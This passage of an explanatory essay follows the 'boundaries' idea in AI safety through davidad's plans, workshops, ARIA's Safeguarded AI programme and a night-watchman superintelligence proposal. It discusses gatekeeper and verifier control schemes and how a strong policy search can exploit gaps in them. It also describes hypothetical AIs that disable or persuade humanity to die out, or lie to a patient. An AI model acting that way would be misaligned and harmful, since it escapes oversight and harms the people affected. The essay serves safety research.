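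Critch answers by distinguishing crossing a boundary from violating it. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a* he imagines two single-celled paramecia, Alex and Bailey, that exchange DNA. Alex opens its boundary in a way that leaves Bailey's decision rule running, so Bailey can decide whether to open its own. If Bailey does, Alex has crossed Bailey's boundary without violating it. The amount of infiltration isn't enough to distinguish this from an attack, since foreign DNA gets inside either way. One also has to know whether Bailey's own decision rule caused its boundary to open.

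Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3b*, uses the example of an electrician to show that consent has a scope. The electrician may enter your home if you agree, and may affect your life through the repairs you asked for. He may also joke about a television series while you are on the phone, but he may not hack your thermostat to email your mother from your account, even to ask her to bring wire cutters. Critch wants AI systems to have a scope as well as a goal, with the scope limiting what they may do, and even what they may think about, in pursuing the goal.

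A boundary protocol would turn such permissions into the formal rule that davidad could not yet write down in 2024. During surgery, a patient under general anaesthetic makes no decisions, so the condition that Bailey's decision rule keeps running is not met. The protocol would need to store earlier consent, specify what it covered and provide for patients who arrive unconscious. It would also need to distinguish free consent from consent that somebody has engineered, because a manipulated patient's decision rule still runs normally and produces consent.

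Critch recognizes this last difficulty. He treats letting someone change your preferences as opening a boundary, and observes that there is no accepted rule for when that is right, nothing comparable to Bayes' theorem, which determines how far evidence should move beliefs. He hopes to learn from embryos, whose cells open and close channels between one another as they build a body. He also conjectures that colonies of living systems tend to develop standard protocols for respecting boundaries, and suspects there is a theorem to that effect, though he labels this speculation.

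### Refraining and enforcing

Even with a working protocol, somebody would have to decide whether the AI should only avoid violating boundaries itself or also stop everyone else from violating them. In the first case it would be allowed to stand by during a massacre, but to enforce boundaries on everyone it would have to be able to overpower anybody on Earth.

Davidad's proposals include both an AI that refrains from violating boundaries and one that enforces them against others. His verdict on the withheld cure fits the AI that refrains. A reader asked whether the verdict still held if the disease was about to violate the patient's boundary. For an enforcing AI it presumably would not, since davidad expected his architecture to prevent deaths from pandemics. Under his Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis, the AI moves from refraining to enforcing once its initial allowance for other people's violations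 runs out. It is then close to the night-watchman and carries the risk, which davidad had acknowledged, that a single failure would lose everything.

When a commenter said that killing Hitler in 1940 would have been ethical, Lakin wondered whether the theory needed a rule to minimise net violations, so that violating one person's boundary could be right if it prevented many other violations. He was reluctant to add one because it came close to utilitarianism, which he called "gross". A reply under his 2024 post favoured technology that helps people defend their own boundaries. This would reduce the need for an enforcer, though it's hard to see how it would protect anyone from a hostile superintelligence.

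Neyman (2025) described an enforcer, an artificial superintelligence (ASI), in more detail in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*. He assumes that people have basically worked out how to align AI, but that rival powers are racing and may go to war. A leading power, or the United States and China by treaty, builds the ASI to keep the peace. It prevents invasions, genocides, large bioterror attacks and rival superintelligences, and leaves ordinary murders to the police. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the ASI would warn Russia that the attack was bound to fail and, if necessary, destroy the weapons without injuring anyone. The major powers could amend its duties or retire it by consensus. Neyman learned only after writing the proposal that Drexler and davidad had considered a very similar idea in 2022.

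Several replies were about where to draw the boundaries. One reader asked what the night-watchman should do if China sent police officers to Taiwan to make arrests, or if a region tried to secede from a state that was committing genocide against its people. Measuring boundary violations can't settle such disputes until somebody has decided which boundaries belong to whom. Another reader worried about propaganda, because it is harder to tell legitimate influence from illegitimate influence than to spot an invasion.

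A different reply concerned the bargaining problem Critch began with. War is currently the fallback when states fail to agree, and if the night-watchman abolishes it, another fallback will shape every negotiation. On Earth this could be present property rights, but nobody has property rights in distant space. Any fallback chosen there favours somebody, and a power that expects to lose by it may oppose the whole scheme.

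One reader thought a global monopoly on violence "alarmingly close to global authoritarianism" and preferred to speed up defensive technology, or at least to have several night-watchmen with separate territories. Another argued that anyone who could align a night-watchman might do better to build an AI that maximises flourishing. That objection is stronger against Neyman than against davidad, who wanted a narrow specification because he doubted there was time to align an AI with everything people value.

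### Lessons from deontology

Deontology is the family of ethical theories that judge acts by duties and prohibitions, and not mainly by their consequences. In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, D'Alessandro (2024) argues that deontology is not necessarily safe to build into a machine, even though many of its rules forbid harm.

Many deontologists hold that the reasons against causing a harm are much stronger than the reasons for providing a benefit of the same size. Having a child creates a person who will feel both pain and pleasure. Unless the pleasure dramatically outweighs the pain, the principle makes having the child wrong, and a powerful AI that reasoned this way might want humanity to end. Most deontologists would restrain it by making the rules agent-relative, which means that each agent must avoid breaking the rules itself but need not minimise violations by everyone.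 An AI following agent-relative rules wouldn't kill people to stop them from having children.

D'Alessandro finds two ways around this restraint. First, the AI might act now to prevent its own future wrongs. If it expects people to use it to create 10²³ or more new beings, disabling the roughly ten billion people who exist may look like the lesser wrong. Second, it might prefer that others follow the rule too, and persuade humanity to die out voluntarily.

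A boundary specification blocks the first route fairly well, since it doesn't forbid creating people, and killing them clearly violates it. The second route is more worrying because persuasion passes through the senses. An AI tasked with minimising violations would even have a motive to prevent births, since nobody can violate the boundary of a person who is never born.

D'Alessandro also explains why adding absolute prohibitions to an AI's other principles is difficult. Almost every act has some chance of causing serious harm, so forbidding all such acts would leave the AI unable to do anything. A threshold of acceptable risk avoids this problem but gives no guidance when every option exceeds it. An AI that has to choose between causing a thousand deaths and causing human extinction must choose the thousand deaths. Davidad's night-watchman formula, on its plainest reading, doesn't ensure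 this because it scores one killing the same as eight billion.

In an online comment, D’Alessandro wrote that boundary-based ethics shares "lots of DNA" with libertarian deontology, which rests on a person's right to own themselves. He advised supporters of boundary-based ethics to read the libertarian literature, which goes back to Robert Nozick in the 1970s, before reinventing it. Davidad acknowledged that his phrase "night watchman" came from Nozick. In his paper, D’Alessandro grants that libertarian rules may avoid some of the dangers of other deontological theories, but notes that they have trouble with a monopolist who buys up all of a vital resource and with a hobbyist who engineers deadly viruses in a garage. The monopolist resembles the destroyer of food in davidad's test cases, and the hobbyist violates nobody's boundary until a virus escapes.

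He also pointed to the republican tradition in political philosophy, which distinguishes non-interference from non-domination. A slave whose master happens to be kind suffers no interference but remains dominated, because the master could interfere at any moment. A perfect night-watchman would dominate everyone alive in the same way. Davidad's boundary score counts only violations that occur, so everyone's score would be 0.

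### The world-model and the search for a policy

The checker computes all of these scores inside the world-model. If the model leaves out the way a policy would cause a harm, the harm doesn't show up in the scores and the policy passes. Davidad once criticised the computer scientist Stuart Russell, arguing that no formal model can prove anything about the real world because a model is not the same as the world it describes. He later agreed with Russell that people could plausibly make good enough models.

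Readers of Kolly and Segerie's explanation asked how accurate the world-model would have to be. One reader with years of experience in quantum chemistry wrote that simulating a cube of material one nanometre wide took days on hundreds of processor cores, and that such simulations could not reliably predict whether a material would be a superconductor. If an AI designed a machine that relied on a subtle quantum effect, a coarser model wouldn't show what the machine does. Others expected specialised AI systems to take over that kind of calculation. Davidad expected the world-model mostly to consolidate what science already understands, and doubted that an AI could deduce much new physics from existing data.

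Another reader asked for a much smaller guarantee, that a screen correctly shows which programs are running on a computer, and questioned whether the world-model would have to know every undiscovered security flaw. Someone suggested in reply that it would not, because training could penalise any action that the model can't rule out as exploiting such a flaw. The reader agreed that this was easier, but doubted that anyone could soon make it work for an AI that does useful things. The reader also had no idea how to begin proving that a sentence won't persuade people of something they would not have approved of beforehand.

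People may be the hardest part to model. One commenter doubted that anybody could model societies and markets reasonably accurately over long periods. Davidad also wants the model to stay very uncertain about human behaviour, but this weakens his own test for piercing. The test relies on detecting an increase in prediction error, which is harder when the model of a person is vague.

Soares's main doubt was about the search for a policy that satisfies the theorem, which he wrote was essentially the task of building and aligning a generally intelligent AI. He had told Drexler that if designers divide a system into separate services, either the services are too weak to matter or one of them is intelligent enough to contain the whole alignment problem. Davidad accepted that the policy search would be that service, and said that the formal specification and model-checking would keep it aimed at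 the right objective. He didn't mind being accused of avoiding the central problem, if that problem was to build a system humanity could defer to forever. His plan was a compromise for a world with little time, and something more ambitious would have to follow.

Soares also noted that any system capable of finding the policy puts adversarial pressure on the theorem. Even if the checker is sound, a strong enough search may settle on a policy that passes only because the world-model or the specification leaves something out.

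## What did the workshops and ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme do with the idea?

In early 2024, work on davidad's proposal continued at two workshops on boundaries and at ARIA. Chris Lakin ran the workshops with help from a $40,000 grant from the blogger Scott Alexander, and participants tried to improve the definition of a boundary. Davidad had joined ARIA, where his Safeguarded AI programme had a budget of £59 million. ARIA funded work on the world-models and proofs that any safety specification would need.

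### Two workshops

*Apply to the Conceptual Boundaries Workshop for AI Safety* (Lakin, 2023) advertised a workshop in Austin, Texas, and invited people who knew about formal computer security, agents that are part of the world they reason about, or gap junctions, the channels through which neighbouring cells exchange molecules. Thirteen people met from 10 to 12 February 2024. Lakin lists davidad, Critch, Garrabrant, Demski and Miyazono among them, and several of these attendees had found problems with Critch's definition. The Foresight Institute, the Long Term Future Fund and the donor Blake Borgeson supported the event.

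The workshop was held to find out what people wanted from boundaries and which approaches looked promising. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, davidad had hoped that Critch, perhaps with help from others at the workshop, could indicate how to formalise boundary protocols, the rules for consent.

The second event was the five-day Mathematical Boundaries Workshop in Berkeley that April. Lakin, Miyazono and Manuel Baltieri, who had been in Austin, invited more mathematicians, many of them category theorists, who study how structures relate and combine. The organisers wanted a model concrete enough to use eventually in real situations. Davidad couldn't attend, and few people came to both workshops.

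*Ontological Commitments for Boundaries* is an account of the workshop by one of several participants from the Topos Institute. On the Friday morning, Nathaniel Virgo gave a talk on the good regulator theorem, according to which a good controller must, roughly, behave like a model of what it controls. In the afternoon a small group listed all his key words and symbols and found that they disagreed about nearly all of them. Virgo had written *h*: *E* × *A* → *E* × *A*, thinking of *E* and *A* as sets and *h* as a function. One listener was translating this into fibrations and another into polynomial functors, which are more abstract structures. Its author had come to discuss what "boundary" and "boundary violation" mean, but people were still negotiating the meanings of "system" and "dynamics". The author concluded that organisers of any later workshop should fix the meanings of such words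 beforehand.

As a starting point, the author proposed David Jaz Myers's double categorical systems theory, which has three basic notions:

- An interface is a type of connection to the outside.
- A system is something that has a given interface.
- An interaction connects several interfaces, so that the systems behind them form a larger system with an interface of its own.

For example, a thermostat might take in a temperature and output an on-off signal, while a room takes in heat and outputs a temperature. Connecting them gives a heated room whose remaining interface is with the weather. In symbols, if systems S₁, …, Sₙ have interfaces s₁, …, sₙ, and φ connects these into an interface *t*, then Sys(φ)(S₁, …, Sₙ) is a system with interface *t*.

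Four things remained undefined: the state space, which is the set of conditions a system can be in; a forward-closed part of that space, which a system never leaves once it has entered; time; and "part of a system". These gaps matter because the three notions alone can't express a boundary violation. If an interface includes every way the outside can affect a system, nothing can bypass it, and a knife wound is just another input. To call the wound a violation, one has to mark off part of a larger system as a person and allow outside influences to reach that part without going through its interface. The author wanted state spaces for a closely related reason, to describe ways of dividing a system that its dynamics don't preserve.

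Other participants wrote about nondeterminism and about generalising the law of requisite variety, which holds that a controller needs enough different responses to counter the disturbances it faces. One group looked for a way to track gliders, patterns that travel across the grid in Conway's Game of Life and raise the same difficulty as Demski's grasshopper. Miyazono hoped later work would let someone specify a violation in one scientific model and reliably identify it in another. Davidad needed something similar for boundaries to keep their meaning as an AI's way of describing the world changed.

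### From the Open Agency Architecture to Safeguarded AI

In March 2024 davidad wrote that his ARIA programme thesis had largely superseded his draft of the Open Agency Architecture. The thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), proposes a "gatekeeper", an AI system that works out the consequences of another AI's actions and keeps that AI within agreed limits.

Building one takes three kinds of work, all starting from frontier models, the most capable general AI systems. Some models help human experts write the world-model and the specification. Others search for a proof that a controller satisfies the specification, and a simple, formally verified checker confirms the proof. A training loop turns another model into a controller that is easier to verify. If verification of the main controller fails, a backup takes over that performs less well but is safe in more situations.

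Much of the OAA survives in this plan, including the experts who review the world-model and the bargaining among stakeholders, but Critch's boundaries do not appear in it. The obvious place for them was the programme's first technical area, whose central task is to develop a "meta-ontology", the framework in which an AI describes whatever kinds of thing exist. Davidad had told Lakin that it might be a good idea to build boundaries into an AI's meta-ontology. For this area he wanted a modelling language that could combine differential equations, Markov processes and many other formalisms, so that a model of an epidemic could show how a lockdown changes the demand for electricity. For combining the pieces, he cites Myers's systems theory, which the Topos author also recommended. He was already drawing on it in questions he drafted for a programme workshop in December 2023, so he didn't get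 it from the boundaries workshops.

His example of a specification uses harm instead of boundaries. It limits the probability that a controller harms somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. This fits his earlier verdict that withholding a cure pierces no boundary, but doing nothing isn't always a sensible baseline. Suppose a controller runs a power grid, and doing nothing would cause a blackout that injures everyone. Nobody the controller injures would then count towards the limit, because they would have been injured anyway. Its designers would have to compare it with the existing controller or some other sensible baseline.

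Davidad wanted applications that scientists already understood in principle, where small differences in starting conditions don't make predictions unreliable. His examples included balancing an electricity grid, managing supply chains and improving clinical trials. Boundaries are less necessary for narrow tasks like these, because an engineer can write down safe limits for a grid's voltage without a theory of what separates a person from the world.

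He still hoped to end the acute risk period. In an appendix, he modelled two powers choosing between mainstream AI and AI with safety guarantees. Whether they can agree on the safe route depends on how long it takes and how much of unconstrained AI's economic value it retains in the meantime. He estimated that people expected 30 years and 3 per cent, which made cooperation undesirable. A successful programme might change these expectations to 13 years and 6 per cent. Each power would then do best by cooperating, provided the other did too. The systems they built would eventually defend humanity against rogue AIs, a large part of the night-watchman's job, for which the thesis does not include a specification.

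### A definition of harm without boundaries

Less than a week after the second boundaries workshop, scientists who had independently arrived at similar plans met in the same city for the *Guaranteed Safe AI Workshop*. The resulting position paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), put these plans into a common framework. Its seventeen authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but not Critch or Garrabrant.

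The framework has three parts. The world-model, as in the OAA, gives a set of probability distributions over what happens next. A safety specification takes a policy and a world-model and returns a number between 0 and 1. A verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result is in a range that people have agreed to permit. Modelling people doesn't require predicting exactly what they will do, because the verifier can check every behaviour in a set of possible ones.

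A proof about a model applies to the real world only as far as the model is accurate. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of *n* steps, a policy that is certain to meet its specification in the model will meet it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.0001, this lower bound is about 90 per cent over 1,000 steps but only 37 per cent over 10,000. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited time and verifying it again before it continues. This favours the version of davidad's plan in which a specification has to hold for weeks rather than decades.

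The paper also ranks specifications from level 0, which means no specification, to level 7, which covers everything humans might want in all contexts. Level 3 is for hand-written rules about limited properties, such as a robot not hitting anything, and level 6 is for hand-written rules about comprehensive safety properties, which are much harder to express. Davidad's property Q would probably belong at level 6, just below something as complete as coherent extrapolated volition. The framework keeps his idea that a specification's score should have a maximum, so that a system can satisfy the specification completely and then has no reason to seek a higher score. But the paper doesn't use boundaries in the ranking or in the definition of harm it offers as a starting point.

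That definition uses a causal model in which each outcome has a utility between 0 and 1. The model also has a default utility, *d*, which represents what is normal in the circumstances. An event *x* causes harm if two conditions hold:

- the actual outcome, *o*, is worse than the default: u(*o*) < *d*;
- for some alternative *x*′, the fact that *x* happened instead of *x*′ caused *o* instead of a better outcome, *o*′: u(*o*) < u(*o*′).

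Davidad's example of a surgical patient shows how this differs from a boundary. Suppose that living with an untreated tumour has a utility of 0.3, the default is also 0.3, and a successful operation raises the patient's utility to 0.8. The operation isn't a harm, even though the blade crosses a boundary, the patient's skin.

Suppose an AI lies to the patient, who then refuses the operation. With a default of 0.3, the lie isn't a harm either, because the patient ends up no worse off than the default. If patients normally have the operation and the default is 0.8, the lie is a harm, since the truth would have led to a better outcome. The definition can therefore count manipulation, which Critch's infiltration misses, but whether a lie counts as a harm depends on who sets the default.

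The definition of harm also handles autonomy poorly. With the same numbers, a surgeon who operates on the patient by force causes no harm, unless somebody has lowered the utility of that outcome to reflect the patient's refusal. Davidad had wanted boundaries to help formalise respect for autonomy as well as the avoidance of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that applying their definition in a complex world-model would be "to put it mildly, a challenge". They also warn that a proxy for harm may work in normal situations but fail once a capable system optimises for it, a risk that also applies to any measure of boundary violation.

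### The pivot of 2025

The programme originally had three technical areas: the modelling and proof tools, the machine learning needed to use them, and applications. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from that November, davidad explained why he had cancelled the machine learning area. Every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. He had planned to fund a dedicated team to train AI systems for the programme, but he now thought that many of the abilities he needed would soon arrive without one. Shortly before applications closed, he told colleagues that he would probably select nobody. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop at once, so they cancelled the area then.

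Davidad decided to put more effort into the tools and extend their use from physical control systems to software, hardware and groups of AI agents. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between parts of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems. These connections once used dedicated wires but now often use the internet, and AI is making sophisticated attacks easier. He also expected AI companies to train their models with the tools. A model can write code that passes a set of tests without being correct, but a checker that requires a proof covering every case is much harder to fool.

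Nora Ammann, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, succeeded davidad as Programme Director, and he became Technical Advisor. In May 2026, Ammann published a second version of the thesis in *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA had moved the £18 million intended for machine learning to the tools. Ammann wrote that the programme was also changing direction because timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. It would instead try to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity, and would finish at the end of 2027.

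The new thesis uses "boundary" only in its ordinary senses, for the lines between organisations and between hardware and software. Specifications still include limits on the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. But the programme's view of AI has changed considerably since davidad's 2022 plan, which assumed that training would produce the most dangerous system consistent with its objective. Ammann leaves open whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030, and notes that the value of their help depends partly on how well aligned they are. The checker still protects against false proofs.

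The choice of specification has also become less philosophical and more political. Ammann wants groups of stakeholders to deliberate about acceptable risks, aiming for specifications close to what "affected publics would endorse on reflection". This is closer to Miyazono's suggestion that law and custom settle some boundaries than to davidad's search for a property that any capable mind would recognise. It is easier to see how deliberation would work for a power grid, whose users can be consulted, than for an AI that acts on the whole world.

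Software is also an easier place to start because formal verification has a track record there. In an earlier programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, formally verified components such as the seL4 operating-system kernel held up when testers attacked real systems, including a manned helicopter. The effort needed for such proofs has scaled poorly with the size of the system, and Ammann hopes that AI tools will change that. As more is verified, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to audit. Although programmers can agree on what counts as a crash, people disagree about what violates a person's boundary, and faster proof tools wouldn't settle that.

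Davidad's recent statements leave it unclear whether he would still put boundaries at the centre of a specification. He didn't mention them in the ARIA interview. By 2026 he had become more optimistic, which makes an emergency specification less urgent than it seemed to him in 2022, but doesn't affect whether boundaries would be the right thing to specify if people needed one.
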